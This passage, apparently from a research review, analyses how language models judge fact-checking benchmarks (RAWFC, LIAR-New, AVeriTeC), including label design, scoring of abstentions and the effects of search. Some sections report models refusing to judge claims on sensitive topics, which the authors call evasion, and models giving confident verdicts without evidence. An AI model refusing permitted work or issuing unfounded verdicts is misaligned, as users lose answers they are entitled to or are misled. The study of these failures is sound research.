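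A judge could do very well on RAWFC without ever recognising partial truth. Suppose it correctly settles 40 of the 67 true claims and 40 of the 66 false ones, and answers half-true to the other 120 because it doesn't know. It would match all 67 half-true claims and reach a macro F1 of 0.74, higher than any of the published results below, and a reader couldn't tell from the score that its half-true answers only meant it was unsure. A real judge would be unlikely to manage this, because it would have to remain unsure about every half-true claim, even after reading a report that confirmed the accurate part.

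### The published scores

Yang and colleagues tested CofCED, their own trained network, which selects reports and sentences before choosing a verdict. Kong and colleagues also list a result for DeReC, a 2025 system that retrieves evidence and passes it to a small classifier. The table gives macro F1 out of 100.

| System | Model that chooses the verdict | RAWFC | LIAR-RAW |
|---|---|---|---|
| CofCED | Trained network | 51.1 | 28.9 (six labels) |
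| HiSS | GPT-3.5 | 53.9 | 37.5 (six labels) |
| L-Defense | RoBERTa, reading cases written by GPT-3.5 | 61.2 | 30.5 (six labels) |
| DeReC | DeBERTa classifier | 64.6 | Not listed |
| REFLEX | LLaMA-2 7B | 65.0 | 50.6 (three labels) |

The rows are not fully comparable. Zhang and Gao calculated F1 from average precision and average recall, the second formula that Opitz and Burst describe. By that formula, CofCED scores 52.0 on RAWFC instead of 51.1, so HiSS's lead over it was about two points. Wang and colleagues report the best of ten runs, which favours L-Defense over a system that was run only once. REFLEX's lead on LIAR-RAW was on an easier task, because Kong and colleagues merged the six ratings into three. They also removed claims without evidence, which cut the test set from 1,251 claims to 855.

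RAWFC's test set has only 200 claims, so chance has a large effect on scores. Kong and colleagues repeatedly resampled the claims and estimated a 95% margin of about 6.6 points either way for REFLEX's best score. REFLEX's 0.4-point lead over DeReC corresponds to less than one claim. The 14-point gap between REFLEX and CofCED is much harder to attribute to chance.

*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), which analyzes errors on AVeriTeC and other datasets, concludes that a gap of less than 5 accuracy points may reflect noise in the labels rather than a better model. Comparing two systems claim by claim would be more precise than comparing their margins of error, since both judge the same 200 claims.

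None of the papers on CofCED, HiSS, L-Defense and REFLEX gives a verdict score for each label or a confusion matrix for its system. REFLEX's average of 65 could therefore come from 45 on half-true and 75 on each of the other two labels, or from 75 on half-true and 60 on each of the other two. Wang and colleagues publish two confusion matrices, but these show how ten volunteers judged 30 claims with and without L-Defense's explanations.

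The breakdown matters because a high success rate on half-true claims can come from the order of the prompt, without either partial truth or doubt playing a part. In an extreme case from Kong and colleagues' appendix, LLaMA-2, before any training, saw three worked examples, the last of which was half-true. It then called 842 of the 855 LIAR-RAW claims half-true. Since it gave other verdicts only 13 times, it must have been right on at least 156 of the 169 claims whose reference label was half-true. Kong and colleagues attribute the skew to recency bias, a tendency to copy the last example.

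*Beyond Binary* (Albertson, Latifah and Chen, 2025) reports scores for each label in a related test on PolitiFact claims. It combined half true with mostly true into "somewhat true" and left out mostly false. Leaving out mostly false, one of the labels closest to half true, probably made the task easier. Given the claims alone, the classifier scored an F1 of 58 on true, 63 on somewhat true and 60 on completely false. Adding summaries of search results raised the scores for true and completely false to 72 and 70, but somewhat true only to 65.

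The middle score reached 74 when an LLM rewrote the summaries to add hedges such as "reportedly" and "appears to". Albertson and colleagues take this as evidence that nuanced wording helps to identify partial truth. But rewriting the summaries to remove hedges also raised the score, to 70, so more than half of the gain didn't depend on adding them. Hedges usually express doubt about whether something happened, so a classifier that relies on them may be detecting uncertainty even where the label means partial truth.

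Models may also score highly on RAWFC partly because they remember Snopes articles from their training. REFLEX's best version receives no evidence and judges each claim from what the model already knows. LLaMA-2 reached a macro F1 of 26.4 when trained only on claims and verdicts, and 60.6 when also trained to write Snopes's explanations, before any adjustment of its internal activity. The explanations may have helped the model use its general knowledge, and may also have helped it recall Snopes articles, which were online before LLaMA-2's release and could have been in its training data. Newer models are even more likely to have seen them.

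A good RAWFC score therefore shows that a system can reproduce much of Snopes's sorting into three groups, but not how it does so. To find out whether the system recognises partial truth, researchers could restore the original ratings of the 67 half-true test claims and score mixtures and unproven claims separately. They would also have to read the explanations, because an uninformed system can label a mixture correctly by luck.

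Explanations can be unreliable too. In an example from Kong and colleagues, PolitiFact had given a half-true rating to the claim that health care reform would cut the US deficit by as much as $1 trillion over two decades. REFLEX gave the same rating, but its explanation cited official estimates of $143 billion in savings over ten years and $1.7 trillion over twenty, which would support the claim. The explanation still ended with PolitiFact's standard wording, that the statement was partially accurate but left out important details, without naming any of those details.

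## True, false or no verdict: when models decline to judge

RAWFC's half-true label covers both claims that are partly true and claims that lack evidence. Other researchers have kept doubt separate from partial truth by letting models decline to judge. A "no verdict" should be easier to interpret than half-true, but a model's score then depends on how researchers count the claims it declined to judge. A model may also decline for reasons unrelated to the evidence, such as a sensitive topic.

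### Five models and 61,514 claims

*Facts are Harder Than Opinions* uses 61,514 fact-checked claims in 30 languages, dating from 2007 to 2024. English accounts for 23,215 of them and Khmer, the smallest group, for 118. Five models, relying only on what they had learned in training, labelled every claim true or false, or answered "no verdict" if they couldn't reach one. For scoring, the researchers counted partly false and misleading claims as false.

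The published accuracy figures must leave out declined claims. GPT-4o declined to judge 43.0% of the claims, so it can have judged at most 57.0% correctly, yet its reported accuracy is 73.3%. The last two columns below follow from the published figures.

| Model | Declined | Accuracy on judged claims | Right, of all claims | Wrong, of all claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 73.3% | 41.8% | 15.2% |
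| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.6% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 25.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.4% | 63.8% | 57.2% | 32.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.6% | 54.6% | 40.6% | 33.8% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 36.7% | 53.4% | 33.8% | 29.5% |

GPT-4o ranks first if declined claims are left out. If they count as errors, GPT-3.5 ranks first and GPT-4o falls to third, barely ahead of the larger Llama. If only wrong verdicts are counted, GPT-4o is first again and Mixtral rises from last to third because it declined so often. Under the exam rule described earlier, GPT-4o overtakes GPT-3.5 once a wrong verdict loses more than about 1.6 times as many points as a right one gains.

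Some of the declines were clearly reasonable. One Italian "claim" was only a heading, which translates as "How much Italy and Europe spend on immigration". All five models declined to judge it, although its reference label was "mostly true". GPT-4o also declined to judge a Turkish claim that growth under single-party governments had been double that under coalitions. The other four models wrongly called it true.

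All five models were less accurate on claims stated as facts than on claims expressed as opinions. GPT-4o, for example, was right on 64.8% of the factual claims it judged and 78.8% of the opinions. But the models did not consistently decline to judge factual claims more often, as would be expected if they declined the claims they were most likely to get wrong.

The researchers chart how often models declined to give a verdict in each language, but not on each topic. They do report GPT-3.5's errors by topic, which ranged from 21.9% on health and pandemics to 37.1% on the economy and environment.

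Claims about recent events are a clearer test, because a model without web access can't know what happened after its training. On a further 3,033 claims from August 2024 to February 2025, GPT-4o declined 51.6% and GPT-3.5 declined 34.7%, both more than before. GPT-4o judged 917 (47%) of the 1,970 claims that referred to events after its official training cutoff. Based on the totals, it judged about 52% of the remaining claims, so lacking the relevant knowledge made little difference to how often it declined.

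GPT-4o was nevertheless right on 83.5% of the post-cutoff claims it judged. Later updates may have given it some of the facts, and it may also have judged claims by how plausible they sounded. Guessing "false" can also be accurate, because fact-checkers mostly investigate falsehoods.

### Model size and willingness to answer

*Scaling Truth* (Qazi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 5,000 claims in 47 languages. It used only claims that fact-checkers had rated plainly true or plainly false, so half-truths could not explain why a model gave no verdict. Three of its prompts added an everyday question to the claim, such as "Is this true?", in the same language. A fourth, in English, told the model to act as a professional fact-checker and answer true, false or other.

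Annotators marked any reply to the everyday questions that fell short of a definite true or false as "other", so a finding of partial truth counts as declining, as does a lack of information or an objection to the subject. Llama 2 70B called one claim "partially true, but also partially misleading". For a claim that Muslims had attacked Hindus in a part of Delhi, it replied that it knew of no credible reports. It also declined to say whether photographs showed a bride in a revealing dress, replying that judging people's appearance was inappropriate.

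The smallest model, Llama 2 7B, gave definite verdicts on up to 88% of claims and was right on about 60% of those. GPT-4o gave them on at most 44%, but reached 89% accuracy under the fact-checker prompt. Qazi and colleagues compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which less competent people overestimate their ability.

The comparison treats the share of definite verdicts as a measure of confidence, but that share changes greatly with the prompt. Mistral 7B gave definite verdicts on 45% of claims when asked "Is this true?" and on 98% under the fact-checker prompt, even though that prompt told models to answer true or false only when "absolutely certain". GPT-3.5's share fell from 61% when asked "Is this true or false?" to 37% under the fact-checker prompt. These figures measure how readily a model gives a definite verdict under a particular prompt, which is only loosely related to its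 confidence. Greater caution does not always come with greater accuracy either. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, the larger Llama declined more often than the smaller one and was less accurate.

OpenAI's o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, gave definite verdicts on 72% of claims and was right on 84% of those. This made it right on about 61% of all claims and wrong on 12%, compared with 34% and 4% for GPT-4o under the same prompt. GPT-4o was five points more accurate on the claims it judged, but this may be because it skipped harder ones, since the two models' accuracy did not differ significantly on the claims both judged.

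The share of definite verdicts varied widely by language. Across eight models and the three everyday prompts, it was 67% for English, 58% for Portuguese, 46% for Spanish and 30% for Hindi. Accuracy on the judged claims fell far less, by at most 4.3% relative to English. A similar gap appeared between regions. GPT-4o judged 509 of 1,000 claims relevant to the Global North but only 224 of 1,000 relevant to the Global South, with no significant difference in accuracy.

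The models may have known less about some places and declined the claims they were unsure of. Or they may have tended to decline any claim in a less familiar language, including claims they could have judged correctly. The claims differed between languages and regions, so the comparison can't show which explanation is right.

### Web search replaces refusals with verdicts, including wrong ones

If a model declines because it lacks information, web search should help it reach a verdict. In *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, Yao, Sun and Xue (2025) tested this by having models write news stories that contained errors, such as a report of a volcanic eruption in Massachusetts. They extracted 697 short claims from GPT-4o's stories and asked GPT-4o to judge each one, first from memory and then with up to five Google results. The correct verdicts in the table include a few that GPT-4o reached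 through faulty reasoning.

| Claims | Search | Right | Wrong | No assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 697 | No | 50.1% | 4.7% | 45.2% |
| All 697 | Yes | 70.7% | 13.2% | 16.1% |
| 165 true | No | 86.7% | 2.4% | 10.9% |
| 165 true | Yes | 67.9% | 14.5% | 17.6% |
| 532 false | No | 38.7% | 5.5% | 55.8% |
| 532 false | Yes | 71.6% | 12.8% | 15.6% |

Search produced 144 more right verdicts and 59 more wrong ones. That is worthwhile if a wrong verdict does less than about 2.4 times as much harm as a right one does good. But the whole gain in right verdicts came from false claims. On true claims, search made GPT-4o more likely to be wrong and more likely to decline to judge.

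Yao and colleagues trace 55 of the 92 wrong verdicts to irrelevant search results, 27 to faulty reasoning and 10 to searches that found nothing. Misleading results can reduce accuracy even more. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, Shah (2026) edited the evidence for 190 English claims to make it misleading, and Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 80% to 17%.

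When the search returned no results, GPT-4o still gave a verdict on 74 of 114 claims, even though finding nothing should be a good reason to decline, and 64 of those verdicts were correct. Yao and colleagues suggest that the empty results may have prompted it to guess "false". Guessing "false" works well when three-quarters of the claims are invented, but it would be a poor way to judge an unproven claim such as the mayor's boast about medication errors.

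Commercial chatbots seem to have changed in a similar way. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, regularly asks leading chatbots about false claims in the news. In *August 2024 -- AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2024), it found that they repeated the false claim 18% of the time, gave no answer 31% of the time and debunked the claim 51% of the time. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that a year later they always answered but repeated the false claim 35% of the time. NewsGuard attributes the change to web search.

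Whether the results got better or worse depends on how non-answers are scored. NewsGuard's *One-Year AI Audit Progress Report* (2025) reports that the failure rate fell from 49% to 35% if non-answers count as failures. If they are excluded, the share of answers that repeated a false claim rose from 26% to 35%. The results also vary widely between audits. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) put the rate of repeated false claims at 20%, a month before the 35% result.

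### Telling caution from evasion

A refusal is justified caution if the judge lacks the evidence to decide, and evasion if it could decide but doesn't, for example because the claim is about religion or a powerful politician. A single reply rarely shows which it is. For example, Llama 2's answer about violence in Delhi could reflect a gap in its knowledge or a tendency to avoid discussing religious conflict.

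Researchers can separate the two by changing one feature of a claim at a time. Suppose a judge declines to assess the mayor's boast about medication errors.

| Change | Cautious judge | Evasive judge |
|---|---|---|
| Add the other hospitals' figures | Gives a verdict | Still declines |
| Attribute the boast to a mayor from another party | Declines as before | May give a verdict |
| Replace the boast with a less sensitive one that has equally poor evidence | Declines as before | May give a verdict |
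| Reword the boast without changing its meaning | Declines as before | May give a verdict |

The speaker's identity can also be legitimate evidence. A judge can't check "I said no to these big bank bailouts" without knowing who said it. The test therefore needs claims whose meaning doesn't depend on the speaker. Removing evidence is another useful test, but a verdict without evidence isn't always reckless. Pavlíček and colleagues note that models are often right from memory.

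Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation*, built a dataset that allows an early version of the evidence test. LIAR-New contains 1,957 PolitiFact statements, mostly from October 2021 to November 2022. Three annotators labelled each one by whether the text alone gives a judge enough to work with:

- 927 are "possible", because the claim is clear or the missing context doesn't matter much.
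- 581 are "hard", because important context is missing but a judgment might still be possible.
- 449 are "impossible", because the missing context can't be recovered or there is no claim to check. An example is "The senator said the earth is flat", without the senator's name.

Pelrine and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 sometimes answered 0.5 when told to reply only 0 for false or 1 for true, so they wrote a prompt that allowed 0.5 when the model was uncertain or lacked context. GPT-4 gave that answer 906 times, on about 68% of the statements that annotators considered impossible to judge, 61% of the hard ones and 27% of the possible ones. It therefore declined more often when context was missing, but it still gave a true or false verdict on about 140 of the impossible statements.

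GPT-4 was 81.2% accurate when it had to choose 0 or 1, and 92.3% accurate on the statements it chose to judge when it could decline. If its verdicts on those statements were the same under both prompts, it must have been right on only about 69% of the ones it later declined, so it was mostly declining where it was less reliable. These accuracies should be read with caution because 85% of the statements are rated mostly false or worse. GPT-4 matched PolitiFact on 91.4% of the impossible statements it judged, but it can hardly have checked claims that lacked the necessary information, so many of those matches were probably correct guesses.

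LIAR-New also includes a French translation of every statement, so refusals can be compared across languages on the same claims. When asked to score truthfulness from 0 to 100, GPT-4 refused once in English and 107 times in French. Of the French refusals, 62 were on impossible statements and 30 on hard ones. Missing context strongly influenced which statements GPT-4 refused, but almost only when they were in French. When asked for a 0 or 1 instead, it refused fewer than ten statements in each language.

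Newer models can still choose an answer when none of the options is correct. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes a test in which models had to pick the correct legal holding (a court's ruling on a point of law) from several options or abstain. When the researchers removed the correct holding, Gemini 3.8 Flash abstained 62% of the time but still picked a wrong one in more than a third of cases. GPT-4o mini picked a wrong one 86% of the time. Gemini's abstentions were well targeted, since it abstained only 4% of the time when the correct holding was present.

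A test for evasion has to hold the available information constant. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) compared refusals across otherwise identical prompts and found that they varied with the political content of the request and the country where the developer was based. This comparison can't show that national regulation caused the differences. Neither *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* nor the study by Qazi and colleagues includes a comparable test that changes only the speaker or the sensitivity of a claim, so their results don't show how many refusals came from caution and how many from evasion.

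Asking a model why it refused doesn't solve the problem. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports that models sometimes refused by saying that content might be misinformation, particularly if it covered recent events or allegations against public figures. One explanation cited "specific, recent claims about real people and events that I can't verify". That reason combines missing knowledge with a sensitive subject, and the researchers warn that models have been trained to use this kind of language when refusing.

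### Hedged claims

The wording of a claim can also change the verdict. Van de Sande, Acar and colleagues (2025), in *On Fact and Frequency*, started with statements about climate change that three small models had correctly called false. They rewrote each one in six ways that made it less certain, for example by adding "may" or "it is believed", or by turning it into a question. The models no longer answered "false" for about 25% of the rewritten statements.

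Phrases about belief had the largest effect. With these, GPT-4o mini stopped answering "false" for 44% of the statements and DeepSeek-V2 for 50%. The other kinds of rewriting mostly had effects near the average and did not differ significantly from one another.

Many of these changes may be correct. "Waiting times fell" is false if they rose, but "it is believed that waiting times fell" is true if enough people believe it. Van de Sande and colleagues make the same point and take no position on the right verdict. Their "not false" category includes every reply other than "false", such as "true" or a repetition of the question. The results therefore don't show that hedging made the models believe a quarter of the falsehoods.

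The experiment also lacks a control in which the researchers reworded the statements without making them less certain. Since they began only with statements that the models had called false, any change in verdict would be a move away from "false". They used the majority verdict from five runs, which reduces random variation between runs but not the models' sensitivity to wording. The prompt offered only true and false, so it is unclear whether the models would have chosen "no verdict" for most of the changed answers if they had been given that option.

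### What 2026 models do

Later tests suggest that GPT-4o's high refusal rate is a poor guide to current models. *The Future of Facts* (2026) tested models from the GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 families on both producing and verifying facts. The GPT-5.4 models and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused some requests to produce a fact, apparently more often when the question was harder. No model refused a request to verify one. These tests don't directly repeat the experiment with 61,514 claims, because a model that never refuses might still choose "no verdict" if the prompt listed it as an option.

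Training models to reason may partly explain the change. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) cites a test of 20 models on unanswerable questions, in which such training worsened abstention by 24% on average. o1-preview may therefore judge more claims partly because this training made it less likely to abstain, as well as because it has better knowledge. Greater size can have the opposite effect. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, which gives every judge the same evidence, judges with 27 billion and 122 billion parameters abstained on more decidable claims than one with 9 billion.

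The language gap in accuracy has narrowed for some models. *VeriTaS* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and others on real claims, and only GPT-5.2 and Qwen 3.5 were noticeably less accurate on claims not in English. This result doesn't show whether models still decline to judge more often in Hindi than in English.

Chatbots with web access also continue to repeat falsehoods. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found in January that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time, though it tested only 10 claims. In July, six chatbots debunked about three-quarters of false narratives from Russia, China and Iran, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). NPR counted "muddled" answers as failures, including one from Meta AI that presented a fabricated magazine report as real but said in its sixth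 paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. Neither test compared the same chatbots with and without search, as Yao and colleagues did. None of these 2026 tests repeats the hedging experiment or gives newer models the 0.5 option on LIAR-New.

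## AVeriTeC: separate labels for missing and conflicting evidence

A model may decline to judge a claim because evidence is missing, but researchers can check this only if the reference labels record which claims lack evidence. *AVeriTeC* contains 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had already checked. Annotators gave each claim one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting evidence/cherry-picking. Unlike RAWFC, AVeriTeC has a separate label for missing evidence, but its "conflicting" label still has more than one meaning.

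### What the annotators did

One annotator took each claim from a fact-checker's article and added any missing context, for example that "we" in "We have 21 million unemployed" means Nigeria. Another annotator turned the fact-checker's reasoning into questions, answered them from web pages published before the claim, and chose a verdict. A third annotator saw only the claim, the questions and the answers, and also chose a verdict. If the two verdicts differed, new annotators repeated the second and third steps. If they also disagreed, the researchers discarded the claim.

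Annotators were to choose "not enough evidence" when the evidence left part of a claim unsettled, even if the fact-checker had called the claim false merely because nobody could support it. The annotation guide gives the example of a claim that Kenya's COVID-19 curfew was the country's first nationwide curfew since independence. An annotator found no earlier one, but records of an old curfew might not be online, so the verdict is "not enough evidence". For "Shakira is Canadian", annotators may choose "refuted", because so much is known about the singer that a link to Canada would be easy to find. Missing evidence therefore counts against a claim only if the evidence would probably have turned up had the claim been true.

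The label "Conflicting evidence/cherry-picking" applies to claims on which sources contradict each other and to claims that are technically true but misleading. The guide's example is "Alice has never lost an election", when Alice has only ever run unopposed. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example. The politician Morgan Griffith said in 2020 that the United States had succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years. Emissions fell between 2007 and 2017 but rose again in 2018.

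Under these rules, the mayor's boast about hiring 100 nurses, which omits the 140 who left, gets the same label as the boast about waiting times on which good sources disagree. The boast about medication errors gets "not enough evidence". Annotators split claims with separable parts, so the boast that combines nurses and waiting times would become one supported claim and one refuted claim, with no middle label. Most half-truths of this common kind are therefore split up before anyone chooses a verdict. When the parts can't be separated, a claim with one supported part and one unsettled part gets "not enough evidence", so that label can include claims that are partly confirmed.

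### Agreement and rare labels

To measure agreement, a second set of annotators redid the questions, answers and verdicts for 100 claims. Kappa was 0.619, calculated with chance agreement set at 25% because there are four labels. This implies that the annotators gave the same verdict to about 71% of the claims (0.25 + 0.619 × 0.75). Fleiss' kappa, which estimates chance agreement from how often annotators use each label, was 0.503.

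Agreement of 71% is close to the rate at which fact-checking organisations match each other's exact ratings. But AVeriTeC's annotators had an advantage, because those who wrote the questions and answers also read the original fact-check, including its verdict. The researchers don't report agreement for each label, and 100 typical claims would include only about 15 with a middle label, too few for a reliable estimate.

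Middle labels are even rarer in most of the later test sets. Researchers built these sets for shared tasks, competitions in which teams run their systems on the same hidden claims. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, which used claims that combine text with images.

| Test set | Supported | Refuted | Conflicting | Not enough evidence |
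|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 25.5% | 62.0% | 6.3% | 6.2% |
| 2024 | 17.3% | 66.5% | 4.1% | 12.1% |
| 2025 | 22.2% | 71.9% | 1.7% | 4.2% |
| 2026, text with images | 13.9% | 78.1% | 2.0% | 6.0% |

So few claims have a middle label that overall accuracy barely measures how well a system assigns those labels. *ClaimCheck* (2025) lists results on AVeriTeC's 500 development claims, which teams use to refine their systems. GPT-4o scored 53.2% without evidence, and HerO, a system built on Llama 3.1 70B, scored 75.2% with evidence. A program that always answered "refuted" would score 61.0%, and one that never used a middle label could reach 85.4%.

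### The middle labels in the shared tasks

AVeriTeC's first baseline, built from small trained models, had difficulty detecting conflicting evidence. It classified each question and answer as supporting the claim, refuting it or neither, and returned "conflicting" if it found both support and refutation. Even with the annotators' evidence, only about 10% of its "conflicting" verdicts were right. It often misclassified questions that only added context to a true claim as refutations. Its F1 score was 0.15 on conflicting evidence, compared with 0.59 on not enough evidence.

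Language models still do poorly on the two middle labels, not enough evidence and conflicting evidence. In the 2025 round, the latest to use text alone, none of the seven competing systems scored above 0.1 on either. The winning system, described in *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (Ullrich and Drchal, 2025), had the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3 rate its agreement with each of the four verdicts from 1 to 5, then chose the verdict with the highest rating. It scored 0.33 overall, but 0.10 on not enough evidence and 0.06 on conflicting evidence. The test set had 42 claims labelled not enough evidence and 17 labelled conflicting evidence, so the system earned credit for roughly four of the first group and one of the second.

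These scores count a correct verdict only if the system has also retrieved enough of the annotators' evidence. A correct "not enough evidence" verdict therefore earns nothing when the retrieved evidence doesn't match the annotators' closely enough. To examine verdicts separately from retrieval, Akhtar and colleagues had people read the evidence that the systems had retrieved and choose their own verdicts.

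| Human verdict on the retrieved evidence | Systems gave the same verdict | Systems answered supported or refuted |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 80% | 92% |
| Refuted | 77% | 90% |
| Not enough evidence | 24% | 70% |
| Conflicting | 6% | 88% |

Poor retrieval can't explain this pattern, because the people and the systems judged the same evidence. The sample was small, about 200 pieces of evidence, but the systems clearly tended to label claims supported or refuted where human readers found the evidence insufficient or conflicting.

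Akhtar and colleagues note that some teams dropped the middle labels and that leaning towards "refuted" gives a system an advantage in the competition. When 72% of claims are refuted and only exact matches count, "refuted" is a sensible guess for a system that can't determine what the evidence shows. The low scores therefore partly reflect what teams chose to optimise.

More powerful models did little better in the 2026 round. The winning team, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.55 overall but earned credit for only two of the seven claims with conflicting evidence and none of the 21 that lacked evidence. Of those 21, a team using GPT-5.1 earned credit for three, a team using Gemini 3 Pro for one, and the organisers' much weaker baseline for four. There are too few claims to rank the systems by these differences. Cao and colleagues attribute the poor results partly to the small numbers and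 partly to current models' weakness at reasoning over conflicting or insufficient evidence.

### Four judges with the same evidence

Pavlíček and colleagues gave every judge the same evidence, so that retrieval was not part of the task. They took 300 claims from AVeriTeC's training set and prepared a packet of passages for each, usually eight. Each packet mixed the annotators' questions and answers for that claim with passages that annotators had written for other claims on similar topics. The judge could not search for more evidence and had to return "supported", "refuted", "conflicting evidence" or "not enough information", which was the researchers' name for "not enough evidence".

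By design, the sample included many claims with middle labels. It had 105 supported claims, 105 refuted claims, 45 with not enough evidence and 45 with conflicting evidence. In the table, "decided" means every verdict except "not enough evidence".

| Judge | Right, of 300 | Supported, of 105 | Refuted, of 105 | Not enough evidence, of 45 | Conflicting, of 45 | Decided verdicts | Decided verdicts that were right |
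|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 186 | 72 | 74 | 33 | 7 | 203 | 75% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 156 | 44 | 73 | 38 | 1 | 146 | 81% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 157 | 44 | 76 | 36 | 1 | 159 | 76% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 99 | 19 | 38 | 42 | 0 | 79 | 72% |

The smallest judge, with 9 billion parameters, was right most often. Qwen's 27-billion-parameter model, from the same family, was right on 30 fewer claims, a gap of 10 percentage points (95% interval 4.7 to 15.3). It answered "not enough evidence" 151 times, compared with 93 for the 9B judge. By giving that answer more often, it avoided 22 wrong decisions but lost 35 right ones, and it gained only five correct answers on claims that lacked evidence.

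Whether this caution is worthwhile depends on how harmful a wrong decision is. Under the exam rule described earlier, but with a point for a correct "not enough evidence", the 9B judge scores 186 − 50L and the 27B judge 156 − 28L, where L is the penalty for a wrong decision. The larger judge scores higher when L exceeds about 1.4. A newsroom that feared publishing a wrong verdict could reasonably prefer the larger judge.

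Most of its "not enough evidence" verdicts were wrong by AVeriTeC's labels, though, as were most of the 9B judge's. It was right on only 38 of 151 (25%), and the 9B judge on 33 of 93 (35%). Both rates are above the 15% that a judge would get by giving this verdict to every claim.

The two Qwen judges did almost equally well on refuted claims. They differed mainly on supported claims, 59 of which the 27B judge labelled "not enough evidence". This is probably because the prompt allowed "supported" only if the passages established the whole claim, but "refuted" if a passage contradicted any important part. A judge that applied both rules strictly would miss many supported claims but few refuted ones.

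One claim was that two named men who threw bacon at a mosque had received eight months in jail. A passage in the packet described the incident and the jail sentences but did not name the men. The 9B judge treated the missing names as a minor gap and answered "supported", which matched the reference label. The 27B and Gemma judges answered "not enough evidence" because nothing linked those names to the event. Their answer is a defensible reading of the prompt, but it is scored as an error.

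The Gemma judge and the 27B Qwen judge were both wrong on 124 claims, and they gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. The models come from different developers, so a shared strict reading of the instructions seems a more likely cause than a quirk of one model.

Qwen's larger model also accepted fewer supporting findings when it checked proposed evidence. In a separate procedure, two models proposed quotations as evidence and a third, the auditor, assessed what each quotation established. When the 9B model made the proposals, a 9B auditor accepted 106 supporting findings and a 27B auditor only 68. The auditor's prompt was also strict about covering the whole claim, so this test doesn't separate the model's general caution from how closely it follows instructions.

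### Why the judges missed conflicting evidence

The four judges recognised 7, 1, 1 and 0 of the 45 conflicting claims. These low counts may partly reflect the prompt's definition of the label, which was much narrower than AVeriTeC's. Judges could answer "conflicting" only if some passages established the claim, others contradicted the same assertion, and nothing resolved the disagreement. The prompt did not mention cherry-picking.

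A passage showing that Alice always ran unopposed doesn't contradict the claim that she has never lost an election, so a judge following the prompt should answer "supported". That verdict would be wrong under AVeriTeC's label. The mayor's boast about hiring 100 nurses would cause the same mismatch. Pavlíček and colleagues don't report how many of the 45 claims involve contradictory sources and how many involve misleading omissions. The results therefore show that these judges rarely reproduce AVeriTeC's label with this prompt, but they don't show how well the models detect real contradictions.

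A researcher could test this by sorting the 45 claims into misleading omissions and contradictions, then giving the same judges AVeriTeC's definition. If the judges then found the omissions but still missed the contradictions, the prompt would explain only part of the failure.

### Deciding without the annotated evidence

The researchers then removed the annotated evidence and left only passages written for other claims. Since these passages are irrelevant, a judge that uses only the packet should always answer "not enough evidence". The 9B judge still decided 43 of the 300 claims, and the 27B judge decided 21.

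By the original labels, 27 of these 43 decisions and 17 of these 21 were right. Supported and refuted claims each made up 35% of the sample, so arbitrary choices between those two verdicts would have matched only about 15 of the 43 and 7 of the 21. The judges must therefore have had some useful information.

One likely source is the leftover passages, some of which may have been relevant to the claim by coincidence because they were on related topics. Another is the judge's memory, since it may have learned the answer in training. A judge can legitimately use a relevant passage, even if annotators wrote it for another claim. Deciding from memory breaks the prompt's instructions but can still produce a true verdict, so whether it counts as an error depends on whether the test measures factual accuracy or reliance on the supplied evidence.

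Other decisions were unfounded. For the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, one leftover passage mentioned a prank website called React 365, which had only the number in common with the claim. In the procedure with several roles, the 9B models treated the passage as proof that the claim came from a prank site and returned "refuted". Neither single judge made that mistake.

The larger judge decided less often with or without the annotated evidence, but by a rough estimate the two judges were about equally able to tell whether they had useful evidence. The estimate uses the hidden-score model from earlier and assumes that each judge decides whenever the evidence seems strong enough to pass a cut. The 9B judge decided on 68% of claims with the annotated evidence and 14% without it, a gap of about 1.5 standard deviations. The 27B judge decided on 49% and 7%, a gap of about 1.4.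 Under this model, the larger judge decided less often because it had a higher cut. Pavlíček and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, that the models differed in how readily they decided and didn't separate the two situations.

### How far the size result reaches

The larger judges in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* also abstained more. But Pavlíček and colleagues cite question-answering research in which large models tended to answer wrongly when the supplied text was insufficient, while small ones more often abstained. Whether a larger model abstains more may depend on the prompt.

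Their own comparison is also a narrow test of model size. All the judges were open models with at most 33 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial systems. The researchers compressed the models' weights to four bits, which saves memory but can reduce quality, and switched off step-by-step reasoning. They had developed the prompt with the 9B model, which may have favoured it, and didn't try one designed for the 27B model. They also ran each judge only once. In a separate test, they gave the 9B judge the passages in five different orders and took the majority verdict. This alone changed whether the judge was right on 8% of the claims.

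Balancing the sample also affects the scores. If each judge kept its success rate on each label, but the labels were as common as in AVeriTeC's 2023 test set, the 9B judge would score about 67% and the 27B judge about 59%, a smaller gap than on the balanced sample. Always answering "refuted" would score 62%, more than the 27B judge, whereas any constant answer scores at most 35% on the balanced sample.

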